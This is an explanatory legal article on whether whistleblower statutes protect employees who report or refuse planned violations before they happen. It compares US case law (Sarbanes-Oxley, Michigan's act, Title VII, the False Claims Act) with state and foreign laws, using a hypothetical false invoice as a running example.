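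*Wiest* probably remains binding in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Trial judges there must follow the appeals court's precedents, and a later three-judge panel normally cannot overrule an earlier one. If the full court reconsidered the question, it could reach the same result without deference by adopting Vanaskie's argument about the statute's purpose. But it would have to explain why its reading of "constitutes" is the best one, and *Wiest* contains no such explanation.

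Elsewhere, *Sylvester* now has only persuasive weight. Under the older doctrine of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve. The Second Circuit had already treated *Sylvester* this way in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). Christian Nielsen, a fire engineering manager, lost his job after complaining that a subordinate had let safety designs be marked as approved without reviewing them. The court found *Sylvester* persuasive on the point that an employee's report need not relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws, and left open whether *Sylvester* deserved *Chevron* deference. Nielsen still lost, because he had not shown that a reasonable person would have seen a violation of those laws.

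In a footnote, the judge doubted *Sylvester*'s further claim that an employee's complaint need not approximate the elements of fraud. Other courts could likewise accept some parts of the opinion in *Sylvester* and reject others. The board's passage on future violations would be fairly easy to reject, because it is brief, relies mostly on cases about mistaken beliefs and does not answer *Livingston*. Brown's separate opinion makes a better case for the same rule.

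*Loper Bright* may have made the biggest difference in the Fourth Circuit itself. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute could displace a court's earlier reading. An employee there could have argued that *Sylvester* had superseded *Livingston*, although the employer could have replied that the court in *Livingston* had found the present tense clear. After *Loper Bright*, the employee can no longer make that argument and would have to persuade the Fourth Circuit that *Livingston* was wrong, perhaps by pointing out that the court has since overruled the discrimination case on which *Livingston*'s timing rule depended.

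### A product launch at Salesforce

A Massachusetts case shows how trial judges have handled a warning since *Loper Bright*. Karl Wirth was a senior vice president at the software company Salesforce. The company planned to announce at a September 2022 conference that its customer data platform updated in "real time", but Wirth had told colleagues for months that the product was not ready. On September 7, two weeks before the conference, he messaged a marketing colleague that the company was about to launch it "in a big way" although it would not work in real time for another nine months. Salesforce dismissed him two days later.

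Wirth sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and in September 2024 Judge Kelley refused to dismiss the case. She held that he had adequately shown a belief that the company's plans to make false statements could result in securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Salesforce Vice President Advances Retaliation Lawsuit* (2024). His claim could proceed even though the company had not yet made the announcement when he objected to it.

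Wirth lost in 2026 for a different reason. Judge Murphy held that his messages had not put Salesforce on notice that he was blowing the whistle, according to *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026). Employees complain about deadlines all the time, and Wirth had written about whether the product was ready, without mentioning shareholders or fraud. The judge did find that a jury could consider it reasonable for Wirth to believe that Salesforce planned to announce something untrue and that investors would rely on it.

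Marsha Kazarosian, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told Berkman that a jury should have decided this question. Salesforce knew what it was about to announce and that Wirth said it was untrue, so a jury could have inferred that the company suspected he was alleging fraud. Her argument has some force, since Murphy had to draw reasonable inferences in Wirth's favour. It is also close to Vanaskie's view that an employee who reports the relevant facts does not have to spell out every element of fraud.

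The ruling shows that an employee who objects to a plan may sound as if they simply disagree with it, while one who reports a completed fraud is plainly accusing someone. Lourie drew a similar line in *Reid* between healthy discussion and an instruction to break the law. Employees can reduce the risk of being misunderstood by saying why the plan would be illegal, but some are afraid to. In April 2026 a federal court in California let an employee's claims go to trial although he had never called his employer's conduct "fraudulent". He explained that he "wanted to keep [his] job", the National Law Review reported.

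The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board has meanwhile continued to interpret the act broadly. In June 2026 it ruled on the case of Gloss, a financial controller at the mining company Tata Chemicals North America. Gloss said that he had recorded likely environmental fines to keep the company's financial reports accurate, and that the chief executive had removed planned increases in the amounts set aside for them. The board held that his work on the fines was protected activity, even though preventing misstatements was part of his job. In Minnesota, Grundtner's similar responsibility for keeping procurement lawful had counted against him.

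The controller had also warned that the company might be breaching a loan agreement by not filing certain financial statements with its bank. The board sent that issue back for a hearing, because he might reasonably have believed that certifying compliance without the statements could amount to bank fraud. The board's official summary does not discuss future violations as a separate issue, but it suggests an answer to Jordan's question about which law the Atlantis expenses would have broken, because SEC rules require companies that file financial reports to keep accurate books and records.

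### Do the statutes' words explain the results?

The decisions on both sides interpret short phrases that say nothing explicit about the future:

| Statute | What the employee reports | Decision | Does it cover a future violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Information she "reasonably believes evidences" a violation | *Reid* | Yes, if imminent |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Conduct she "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" | *Livingston* | No |
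| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The same | *Wiest* | Yes, if likely |
| Michigan's act | "A violation or a suspected violation" | *Pace* | No |

One could argue from the statutory text that federal employees should be treated differently from Michigan's. A federal employee discloses information, and the question is what that information is evidence of. Clarke had allegedly already given the instruction when Reid reported it, and it was evidence of what the agency might do next. A Michigan employee, however, has to report an actual or suspected violation. The word "constitutes" falls somewhere in between, because an instruction is conduct and can be evidence of a violation without being one.

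But Lourie did not rely on the word "evidences", and it gives little support for reading the two laws differently. "Evidence of a crime", like "a suspected crime", usually refers to a crime that someone has already committed. Nor is "reasonably believes" clearly broader than "suspected". Both phrases protect an employee who may be wrong about the facts. If anything, Michigan's "suspected" requires less certainty, because a person can suspect something on weaker grounds than she would need to believe it.

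The two Sarbanes-Oxley decisions are better evidence that wording does not explain the split, because the Fourth and Third Circuits reached opposite results on identical words. The courts disagreed about what to do when a statute does not say whether the violation must already exist. Niemeyer relied on the verb's tense, while Vanaskie accepted the agency's interpretation because it served the statute's purpose.

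*Reid* and *Pace* differ in the same way. Lourie would have found that Michigan's act doesn't exclude planned violations, while the Michigan justices would have seen no express mention of them in the federal act.

The federal statute's separate danger clause also gives some support for protecting warnings, because it shows that Congress was concerned with harm that had not yet happened. An employer could answer that Congress knew how to refer to the future and chose not to do so for violations of law. Lourie did not discuss the clause, which supports either side about equally.

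Under Lourie's approach, Barbara Pace would have had a reasonable chance of protection for her report about the stove. The shelter could have argued that her colleague was only discussing the idea, but by Pace's account the colleague had already made up her mind. Reid would have lost under the Michigan court's approach, because the contract was still a proposal when she objected to it.

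## When does unfinished conduct already count as a violation?

The Michigan courts' narrow reading still covers conduct that "has actually occurred or is ongoing". An employee can therefore win by showing that something unlawful had already begun when she spoke, even if the most serious part had not yet happened. The dispute is then over what counts as beginning, because a plan to cheat someone usually involves many ordinary steps, such as meetings, emails and spreadsheets, before anyone loses money.

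### The pay cut at The State Bank

Matthew Wilk was a commercial lender at The State Bank in Michigan. A written plan entitled him to 10 per cent of the fees on certain government-backed loans he generated, payable in the quarter after the bank collected them. In the second quarter of 2020, federal pandemic loans brought the bank nearly $7 million in fees. By Wilk's account, the board waited until the quarter was over and then approved cutting his share to 5 per cent, including on loans he had already made. An email announced the change on July 2.

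Wilk told his lawyer, who wrote to the bank's chief executive on July 7. The letter said the cut violated the state's wages and fringe benefits act and threatened a complaint to state officials. The bank's lawyer replied that the bank had considered a change but had made no formal amendment. On July 29 the bank paid Wilk his full 10 per cent, and two days later it dismissed him without explanation.

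Michigan courts count any licensed lawyer as a "public body" under the whistleblower act because lawyers belong to the State Bar, so Wilk had made a report by talking to his own lawyer. The parties disputed whether he had a violation to report. The trial judge thought he did not and dismissed the claim.

In *Wilk v The State Bank* (2022), two of the three Michigan Court of Appeals judges disagreed. They relied on Wilk's allegations that the board had made its decision, managers had passed it on to staff, and it had "set in motion the accounting and other computations" needed to pay the lower amount. The judges called the approved cut a "specific and concrete act" in furtherance of the plan. They distinguished Barbara Pace's case because she had produced no evidence of any act toward buying the stove.

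Markey (2022) dissented in *Wilk v The State Bank*. The wages act requires employers to pay what they owe when it is due, so in her view the bank could violate it only by failing to pay the full 10 per cent on time. Wilk's complaint conceded that the bank had paid in full.

Markey's reading fits *Pace* better. The majority relied on the phrase "an act or conduct that has actually occurred", but the Michigan Supreme Court was describing the violation itself, and it wrote in the next sentences that the words refer to "an existing violation". The bank's computations had occurred, but the majority cited no law that prohibited them. By the majority's reasoning, Pace might have won if her colleague had telephoned a shop to reserve the stove, a result the justices who decided her case would probably not have accepted.

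The majority stressed that it was ruling on the pleadings, before either side had gathered evidence, and so had to accept Wilk's allegations as true. It therefore assumed that the board had approved the cut and that the computations had begun. Accepting those facts doesn't settle whether they amount to a violation, which is a question of law that judges can answer without evidence.

Wilk had a better argument, which the majority did not develop. Pace lost partly because she never told the shelter's director that she thought the purchase had already happened, but Wilk's lawyer had stated in writing that the cut was a violation. If Wilk reasonably believed that the board broke the law by approving the cut, he was reporting a suspected existing violation, even if he was wrong about when the wages act applies. The court in *Pace* did not decide whether a suspicion can rest on a mistake about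 the law rather than the facts.

The Michigan Supreme Court's 2025 ruling that the act covers violations of the common law may help employees in Wilk's position. That August, the Court of Appeals applied the ruling to gross negligence, according to the State Bar of Michigan. Under the common law of contract, a party can commit an immediate breach by firmly announcing that it will not perform. An employee who learns of a final decision to withhold earned pay could therefore argue that the employer broke the law on the day it announced the decision, before payday. Whether Michigan judges would treat a breach of contract as a violation of "a law" is uncertain.

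Markey's reading left Wilk unprotected even though, he alleged, his lawyer's threat was the only reason the bank backed down from underpaying him. If the lawyer had sent the same letter after an underpayment, there would have been a violation. Markey accepted for the sake of argument that the act ought to cover such cases, but said that only the legislature could change it.

The majority also let Wilk proceed with an alternative claim that the bank had violated public policy by dismissing him for exercising his right to full pay. This kind of claim does not require proof that the employee reported a violation, so it seems to avoid the timing problem. Markey thought the problem remained, because the wages act gives employees a right to correct pay on payday and does not mention a right to demand it beforehand.

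The ruling sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the bank had broken the law or why it fired Wilk. Because the opinion is unpublished, other Michigan courts don't have to follow it. The state Supreme Court does not appear to have reviewed it, and no later decision appears to have adopted its reasoning.

### A plan to dismiss a colleague

A federal court had already protected an employee under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, for opposing a plan that managers were carrying out. Title VII prohibits employers from punishing an employee because he "has opposed any practice made an unlawful employment practice", which is no clearer about future violations than the wording of Michigan's law.

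Donna Santos was a supervisor at Navy Federal, a credit union in Virginia. In September 1996 one of her staff, Tammy Simms, filed an internal complaint of race, sex and age discrimination, partly against Santos. According to Santos, the head of employee relations, Angela Culbertson, then said she would "get" Simms "on principle". An outside lawyer suggested simply firing Simms, but warned that bad performance reviews might look like retaliation. Culbertson decided to give Simms good reviews while managers watched her closely for an apparently neutral reason to dismiss her, such as payroll fraud.

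Santos objected to the surveillance and refused to sign a favourable review she considered misleading. Her manager told her she was "doing [herself] in", and Navy Federal dismissed her in February 1997. Simms resigned the following month.

The trial judge considered each step against Simms separately. He reasoned that closer supervision was administrative and that a good review could hardly harm the person who received it. King (2005), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Navy Federal Credit Union*, considered the steps together and held for the Fourth Circuit that Santos could reasonably have believed she was opposing unlawful retaliation. The good reviews were meant to help the credit union defend itself when Simms sued. Managers had "set in motion a plan", a phrase Wilk later used about the bank's computations.

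King wrote as if the retaliation against Simms was already happening. A year later, his colleague Judge Niemeyer wrote that Navy Federal was probably not yet liable for discriminating against Simms, but that its managers had "unmistakably begun to implement the plan". Niemeyer's account would protect an employee somewhat earlier than King's, from the first clear steps toward a violation.

The decision about Santos gives some support to the majority in *Wilk*, which did not cite it. But retaliation can take many forms, which may include hostile surveillance of someone who has complained, whereas an employer breaks a duty to pay wages on time only by missing the payment. Markey could therefore have accepted the decision about Santos and still voted against Wilk.

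### Harassment that has only just begun

Title VII also prohibits a hostile work environment, meaning discriminatory abuse severe or pervasive enough to change an employee's working conditions. Such an environment usually develops over many incidents, so an employee who complains after the first one may be reporting something that isn't yet illegal.

In *Jordan v. Alternative Resources Corporation*, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit held that, to be protected, an employee had to reasonably believe that a violation "has happened or is in progress" (Niemeyer, 2006). In October 2002, a co-worker of Robert Jordan, a Black network technician at an IBM office in Maryland, shouted a racist remark about the two suspects arrested in the Washington sniper case. Jordan reported it to managers and lost his job a month later. He argued that he had been trying to stop a hostile environment from arising.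 The court rejected the argument because he had alleged nothing to suggest that "a plan was in motion" to create such an environment or that one was likely.

Jordan had also argued that employees face a double bind, because those who report harassment early risk dismissal, while those who wait may lose the right to sue over it for not giving the employer a chance to stop it. Niemeyer called this a false dilemma. He wrote that an employee reports too early only when there is too little to complain about, and too late only after an unreasonable delay. Even an employee who waits too long to sue over harassment is still protected from retaliation for reporting it.

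Judge King dissented, and the full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case by a vote of five to five. Nine years later, it took up the question in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corp.*

Reya Boyer-Liberto, a Black cocktail waitress at a hotel in Ocean City, Maryland, said a restaurant manager threatened her job and called her a racial slur on September 14, 2010, and again the next day. She complained to human resources on September 17. The owner said her complaint prompted him to ask about her performance for the first time, and the hotel dismissed her on September 21. The trial judge ruled against her, relying on *Jordan*.

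This time King wrote for the majority, which overruled *Jordan* as far as it conflicted with the new decision. An employee who reports a single incident is protected if it was physically threatening or humiliating, because she can then reasonably believe that a hostile environment is in progress "although not fully formed". She needs no evidence of a plan or of what is likely to happen next. The court noted that harassers rarely announce their intentions, and that an employer can create a hostile environment without intending to. It also thought that the *Jordan* rule discouraged the early reports that Title VII relies on to prevent harm.

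The court left it to a jury to decide whether Boyer-Liberto had worked in a hostile environment. The jury could reject her harassment claim and still find that the hotel had unlawfully punished her for complaining. Judge Wilkinson would have dismissed the harassment claim but allowed the retaliation claim. The vote on retaliation was 14 to 1, with Niemeyer dissenting, according to the law firm Outten & Golden's *Retaliation Claims Harder to Ditch After 4th Circ Ruling*. He warned that the new standard would produce widespread litigation over offensive remarks. The majority replied that employees would still have to show that an incident was objectively threatening or humiliating, a question judges and juries had been deciding since at least 1993.

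### How much of *Livingston* survives?

Niemeyer relied on *Jordan* when he ruled against Mark Livingston, the training manager at Wyeth, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The full court's 2015 decision undermines that ruling less than it might seem to, because it overruled *Jordan* only in part. The court repeated the requirement that a violation be complete or in progress, citing *Jordan*. But it no longer required evidence of a plan or of likely repetition when an employee reports an isolated incident of harassment.

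Livingston's employer could therefore argue that the timing rule still stands. In addition, the court in *Boyer-Liberto* relaxed the rule partly for reasons specific to harassment, which tends to build up gradually and which employees must often report early to keep their right to sue. A misleading statement to investors, by contrast, is usually a single event.

An employee in Livingston's position might do better to rely on the decision about Santos, which the court left intact in both *Jordan* and *Boyer-Liberto*. He would argue that managers had already started to conceal the training problems, so a fraud was under way even though the audit had not taken place. The *Livingston* dissent came close to this argument, pointing to evidence that supervisors were recording untrained workers as trained. The employee would still have to connect the concealment to a kind of fraud that the Sarbanes-Oxley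 Act covers. The overruling of *Jordan* also helps him because the court put such weight on early reporting, and he could ask it to give early reporting similar weight under the act.

### Plans that are illegal in themselves

Criminal law often prohibits conduct before the harm occurs, and an employee who reports such conduct is reporting an existing violation. For example, a person commits the crime of attempt by intending to commit a crime and going far enough toward committing it. Federal courts generally require a "substantial step" beyond mere preparation, but the test varies from state to state.

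In a footnote to *Pace*, the Michigan Supreme Court noted the shelter's concession that "sufficient steps" toward buying the stove would have been attempted embezzlement, but it did not say which steps would have been enough. Asking about prices almost certainly would not have been enough, while ordering the stove and charging it to the grant probably would have been. If Pace had reported such an order, the Michigan act should have protected her even if the shop never delivered the stove.

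The footnote also suggests that the majority in *Wilk* could have strengthened its argument by identifying a law that prohibits attempts to leave wages unpaid. Steps to carry out a plan are already a violation if a law prohibits the attempt. Some civil laws do cover attempts. The Montgomery County Code, for example, prohibited attempting a discriminatory practice. Jordan also brought a claim against IBM under the Code, but it failed along with his retaliation claim.

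Conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, can begin even earlier. The main federal conspiracy statute also requires at least one of them to take some step toward the crime, which may be lawful in itself, such as making a telephone call. Michigan law requires no such step, so two managers who agree to steal grant money may have committed a crime before either does anything else.

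The number of people involved therefore matters. Pace reported what one colleague intended to do. If she had reported that her colleague and the bookkeeper had agreed to do it together, she could have argued that the conspiracy was an existing violation. By Pace's account, the colleague had hinted that she should disguise the purchase, but she rejected the hint, so the two of them had no agreement. Many states separately prohibit soliciting someone to commit a crime, but the court did not discuss whether the hint was solicitation.

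When employees of the same company plan a violation together, their plan may not count as a conspiracy in a civil case. Many federal courts hold that these employees cannot conspire with one another because the law treats them as a single actor. Courts generally do not apply that rule to criminal conspiracy.

Other laws prohibit a scheme, or a false statement made in the course of one. Under the federal mail and wire fraud statutes, a person who has devised a scheme to defraud commits the crime by using the mail or an electronic message to carry it out, even if the scheme fails. Both crimes are on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's list, so employees in the Fourth Circuit can use them to meet the requirement that the conduct "constitutes" a violation in the present tense. An employee who finds an email sent to further a fraud on investors can report a completed crime, even if the investors have lost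 nothing.

Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is also a federal crime. If a Wyeth supervisor had shown false training records to an FDA inspector, he could have committed that crime immediately, even if the company's deadline was still far off. But the violation that has begun must be one that the whistleblower statute covers. The Sarbanes-Oxley list does not include false statements to the FDA, so reporting this one would not have been enough to protect Livingston under that law.

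### Where does "ongoing" begin?

A violation is ongoing from the first act that the relevant law prohibits until the last. Under *Pace*, earlier acts that merely prepare for it do not count as part of it, so when a violation begins depends on what the law prohibits. If a company must file a document before selling a product, as some AI laws require of developers before release, the violation begins when it sells the product without filing. If the law instead sets a filing deadline, the violation begins when the company misses it, even if the company never sells the product.

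The Fourth Circuit's Title VII decisions are more generous, protecting an employee once managers have clearly begun to carry out an unlawful plan, or after one sufficiently serious incident of harassment. The majority in *Wilk* applied a rule similar to the first to Michigan's act.

The stages of the false invoice help to compare the cases, although harassment fits them only loosely because it often involves no plan:

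| Case | What had happened when the employee objected | Nearest stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pace* | A colleague had said what she intended to do | Decision | Not protected |
| *Jordan* | A co-worker had made one racist remark | No plan; at most a first incident | Not protected in 2006; a jury could now find for him |
| *Livingston*, majority | An employee predicted that managers would mislead auditors | Before any settled decision | Not protected |
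| *Livingston*, dissent | Supervisors were recording false training results | Start | Would have gone to trial |
| *Wilk* | The board had approved a pay cut and computations had begun, by the employee's account | Preparation | Claim allowed to proceed |
| *Navy Federal* | Managers were watching a colleague and creating a misleading record | Preparation or start | Claim allowed to proceed |
| *Boyer-Liberto* | A manager had twice used a slur and threatened the employee's job | Start | Claim allowed to proceed |

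In the invoice example, the manager plans to bill the government on Friday for 200 hours that nobody worked. If presenting the claim is the only violation, none occurs before Friday. But the False Claims Act also prohibits knowingly making a false record material to a false claim, and conspiring to violate the act. If the bookkeeper enters the hours on Thursday, knowing they are false, and saves a draft, an employee who reports the entry to a Michigan public body that afternoon can reasonably argue that a violation already exists. The employer would reply that a record cannot be material to a false claim until there is a claim.

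The manager's decision on Tuesday, however firm, involves only him and is still just a plan under Michigan law. On Wednesday he gives the bookkeeper the order. If she knowingly agrees, they may already have formed a criminal conspiracy. If she refuses, or believes the hours are genuine, there is no agreement to defraud.

The employee should also describe what has already happened. If she tells the public body on Thursday only that her manager is going to cheat the government, she risks a ruling that her report is unprotected, as Pace's was. She would be safer reporting that the company's books contain false hours.

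## Which laws name future violations, and in what words?

Laws that protect reports of future violations describe those violations differently. Minnesota's statute refers to a plan, Arizona's uses the future tense, and others cover violations that are likely or about to occur. The wording affects how early an employee can report and still be protected, and whether protection requires that someone intended the violation.

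| Law | Its words on time | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Whistleblower Act | "violation, suspected violation, or planned violation" | Public and private employees, but not independent contractors |
| Arizona Employment Protection Act | "has violated, is violating or will violate" | Employees, against dismissal only |
| Delaware Whistleblowers' Protection Act | "has occurred or is about to occur" | Public and private employees, and independent contractors |
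| Rhode Island Whistleblowers' Protection Act | "has occurred or is about to occur" | The same |
| SEC Rule 21F-2 (United States) | "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur" | Individuals who report possible securities violations to the SEC in writing |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Great Britain) | "has been committed, is being committed or is likely to be committed" | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors |
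| Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Ireland) | "has been, is being or is likely to be committed" | Workers, including volunteers, shareholders and job applicants |
| Directive 2019/1937 (European Union) | "occurred or are very likely to occur" | People who learn of breaches through their work, including the self-employed |
| Whistleblower Protection Act 2023 (Germany) | Already committed or "very likely" to occur (translated) | The same |
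| Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act (Canada) | "has been committed or is about to be committed" | Federal public servants |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (Japan) | Has occurred or is "about to" occur (translated) | Workers, recent former workers, company officers and, since December 2026, freelancers |

### "Planned violation" in Minnesota

The reporting clause in the Minnesota Legislature's *Disclosure of Information by Employees* (2025) covers violations of federal law, state law and common law. The employee can report to her employer, a government body or the police. The Legislature's *Definitions* defines "report" to include violations by a third party, so she can also warn about what a customer or supplier is planning.

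In the invoice example, Minnesota's wording covers a report made once the manager decides and tells a colleague on Tuesday. It would still cover the report if the invoice were not due until December, because people can plan months ahead. A report of his musing on Monday would probably be too early, since he has not yet planned anything.

The word "planned" leaves out violations that nobody intends. For example, a factory whose filter is wearing out may be certain to exceed its pollution limit next month even though nobody planned it. An employee who warns about this could argue that she is reporting a "suspected" violation. But a court might answer that the legislature would not have added "planned" if "suspected" already covered future violations.

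Minnesota courts have said little about the phrase since 2013, though James Friedlander's case came close to raising it. Friedlander objected to a decision by his employer, the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences, to secretly withhold price concessions from certain healthcare facilities. He believed this would breach a contract and violate California's unfair competition law. Edwards dismissed him in July 2015, citing a lunch that cost more than its policy allowed. According to Bremer and Smith, Edwards argued that his objection did not count as a report because he had made it to people who already knew about the potential violations.

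In *Friedlander v. Edwards Lifesciences Corporation et al*, the Minnesota Supreme Court dropped the requirement that an employee be trying to expose an illegality. Judge Nelson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then refused to dismiss the case. She did not have to decide whether the violation was planned or already under way.

That change may help employees who report plans as much as the word "planned" does. Such an employee often speaks to the person who made the plan, who learns nothing new from her report. Under the old rule, she could lose her case for that reason alone. Bremer and Smith note that a federal judge in another case from 2017 held that a report only has to be "about" a violation and does not have to expose one.

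The employee still has to mention something illegal. In one 2019 case, an employee had asked about a hiring process and whether the employer would choose the most qualified candidate. In another, people at a staff meeting had discussed how managers treated people. Both employees lost, according to Kokoszka. In the second case, the judge found no evidence that the discussion had touched on "actual, suspected, or planned violations of the law". Of the 27 rulings that Kokoszka found from roughly two years after the Supreme Court's decision, only four refused the employer summary judgment or reversed it, which let the claim continue. Causation was a deciding issue in ten, and the employee lost all ten. Even where the law covers reports of planned violations, an employee may therefore lose because she cannot show why her employer dismissed her.

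Minnesota judges also use a test that fits planned violations awkwardly. They assume the facts happened as the employee reported them and ask whether those facts "constitute a violation of law". Applied literally, the test would exclude a report of the manager's decision on Tuesday, because deciding to send a false invoice is not yet sending one. A court would presumably have to ask whether the plan would break the law if carried out, since otherwise the 2013 amendment would have no effect.

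Courts do not always quote the added words. The Minnesota Court of Appeals left out both "planned violation" and the reference to common law when it set out the reporting clause in *Amy Sweasy Tamburino vs. Michael O. Freeman* (2024), eleven years after the legislature had added them. The omission did not affect the result, because the employee was relying on a different clause. But lawyers whose clients reported a plan may need to point the phrase out to the court.

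### Arizona, Delaware and Rhode Island

The Arizona law protects an employee who discloses "in a reasonable manner" that her employer or a colleague "has violated, is violating or will violate" the law. It does not require a plan, so it covers unplanned violations such as the failing filter, and it sets no limit on how far in the future the violation may be. But the employee must have information or a reasonable belief that the violation *will* happen. Someone who thinks only that it might happen has a weaker claim to protection.

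The law is narrower in other ways. The Arizona Legislature's *Severability of employment relationships; protection from retaliatory discharges* covers violations of the state's constitution and statutes but does not mention federal law, so an employee who reports Friday's invoice should describe it as fraud under Arizona's criminal code, and not only as a breach of the federal False Claims Act. She must tell a public body or a manager who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate. The law gives her a claim only if her employer dismisses her, not if it demotes her or cuts her pay.

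Arizona's separate statute for public employees does not use the future tense. Its 2010 text, *Prohibited personnel practice; violation; reinstatement; exceptions; civil penalty*, protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes "evidences" a violation of any law. The federal civil service statute uses the same verb, and in *Reid* the Federal Circuit read that statute to cover imminent violations. An Arizona public employee would have to persuade a court to read the state statute the same way, while a private employee could point to the words "will violate".

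Delaware and Rhode Island each protect an employee who reports a violation that she "knows or reasonably believes has occurred or is about to occur". Both acts have the same name as Michigan's and much of the same sentence structure, including the words "reports or is about to report". But Michigan's act lacks the words "or is about to occur", which might have saved Barbara Pace's claim.

"About to occur" covers violations that nobody planned, but suggests that they must be close in time. A report on Thursday about Friday's invoice should qualify, and one on Tuesday probably would too. If the invoice were due in December, the employer could argue that nothing was about to occur, even if the manager's decision was firm.

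Rhode Island's act covers breaches of federal, state and local law generally, while Delaware's covers only serious departures from certain standards, such as those that protect people from safety hazards or funds from fraud. The false invoice probably qualifies under Delaware's act. In both states, an employee who warns her supervisor only orally must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she did so, so the bookkeeper should send an email on Wednesday.

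### The SEC's rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, the regulator of American financial markets. The SEC's Rule 21F-2 covers reports of a "possible violation" that "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur". The violation may therefore be in the future, and it only has to be possible.

But Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she reports to the SEC before the company punishes her. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Paul Somers, a vice president who was dismissed after reporting suspected securities violations only to senior managers, was not a whistleblower as the law defines the term. An employee who learns that her company is about to mislead investors therefore gains no protection under Dodd-Frank by objecting only to her manager.

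The words about the future also come from the SEC, not Congress. The statute refers to "information relating to a violation of the securities laws". In *Somers*, the Court rejected the SEC's broader definition of a whistleblower because it found the statute clear. An employer could likewise argue that a "violation" must already exist. The employee would have a good answer, since information can relate to a violation that has not happened yet, and Congress left the SEC to decide how people should report. But she would be relying on the SEC's reading of "violation", a word that the Michigan Supreme Court, interpreting another statute, limited to the past and present.

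### "Efforts to stop" a false claim

The Fourth Circuit, which had required an existing violation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, issued the leading appellate decision on the False Claims Act's phrase "efforts to stop 1 or more violations." United Airlines fired Patrick Grant, a technician, after he complained about improper repairs to military transport planes that the airline serviced under a subcontract. In *United States ex rel. Grant v. United Airlines Inc.* (2018), the court held that an employee needs an objectively reasonable belief that the employer "is violating, or soon will violate," the act. It allowed Grant's retaliation claim to proceed but dismissed his fraud claims for lack of detail.

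Grant alleged that the false certifications had already begun, so the court did not need the words "soon will violate" to decide his case. The D.C. Circuit had more reason to consider prevention in 2019, when it allowed a similar claim by Sylvia Singletary, Howard University's attending veterinarian. She had complained about dangerous heat in laboratories that housed research animals, and the university's federal grants required it to meet animal welfare standards. The court read "efforts to stop" to include attempts to prevent a violation.

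For an employee in Virginia or Maryland, protection can therefore depend on whether the company is about to defraud the government or its investors. The Fourth Circuit's reading of the False Claims Act supports her if she objects to a false invoice before it goes to the government, but *Livingston* may defeat her Sarbanes-Oxley claim if she objects to a false statement before it goes to investors. The wording of the statutes gives some reason for this difference, since "efforts to stop" in the False Claims Act describes what the employee is trying to achieve, whereas "constitutes a violation" in Sarbanes-Oxley describes what she is complaining about.

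The clause covers only violations of the False Claims Act, which is why Paul Lisenby lost. It also requires an effort to stop them. Objecting to the manager or alerting the government would count, but telling a friend probably would not.

### Why a refusal can count when a report does not

A refusal clause may protect a bookkeeper who refuses her manager's order to draw up a false invoice, even in a state where a report about the same plan would come too early to be protected. California's refusal clause, Labor Code section 1102.5(c), protects an employee who refuses "to participate in an activity that would result in a violation" of law.

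A refusal clause has to apply before the violation, because an employee cannot refuse to do what she has already done. The word "would" refers to what would have followed if she had obeyed, so she does not have to predict whether her manager will go through with his plan. That prediction often causes trouble for employees who report future violations. There is also a moral reason to treat her differently from someone who only hears about a plan. That person can stay silent without breaking the law, but she must either disobey or take part.

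American courts protected some refusals before legislatures wrote these clauses. In *Phipps v. Clark Oil & Refining Corp.* (1987), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a claim by a gas station attendant who was fired for refusing to violate federal clean-air rules by putting leaded fuel into a car built for unleaded. The same court later observed that the common law had given a claim to employees who refused to break the law, but never to those who reported violations. Because reporting claims therefore exist only by statute, Bremer and Smith explain, they have a six-year time limit. The court accepted that other claims under the act could have different limits, so an employee who both reports and refuses may not have six years for each claim.

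Michigan's courts recognise a similar claim for refusing to violate the law. If the shelter had dismissed Pace for refusing an order to disguise the purchase of the stove, she might have had a claim, even though the whistleblower act did not protect her report of the same plan.

An employee who claims protection for refusing to act, rather than for reporting, must prove that someone asked her to do something. John Grundtner failed on this point, and the colleague who hears of the manager's plan on Tuesday would fail too. Minnesota requires an order, and the employee must tell the employer that she is refusing it because she believes it is illegal. A bookkeeper who leaves the invoice undone without saying why, or blames a headache, would not meet the second requirement.

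She must also show that obeying would have been illegal, and laws differ on what that requires. Under the federal consumer finance statute, passed as part of Dodd-Frank, a reasonable belief is enough. Minnesota requires an "objective basis in fact". In California, a state appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity must be one that would actually result in a violation. The same section of the code protects an employee who *reports* what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation. Refusing therefore avoids the timing problem in California, but the section does not protect an employee who refuses because of a reasonable mistake.

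*Coubal v. Power Systems AHS, LLC*, decided by the federal district court in Minnesota in 2022, shows how an employee who refuses an order can lose under the middle standard. Derek Coubal, a sales representative at a hydraulics company, had worked mostly from home since March 2020. When the company called him back that July, he refused, saying the governor's pandemic orders required everyone working from home to stay there. The orders applied to workers who could work from home, and Coubal knew after 19 years that some of his duties required him to be in the building. Judge Montgomery wrote that an employee needs more than a "conjectural belief" in a violation. She ruled against him on both his refusal and his report, and accepted that the company had dismissed him for abandoning his job.

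Amy Sweasy Tamburino, a Minnesota prosecutor, drafted the first criminal complaint against Derek Chauvin for the murder of George Floyd. She then refused to continue working on the case because she believed that the county was prosecuting three other officers in breach of the rules of professional conduct. The Minnesota Court of Appeals revived her whistleblower claim in 2024. The county had accepted for the appeal that her withdrawal was protected activity, so the court did not decide whether she had an objective basis for her belief.

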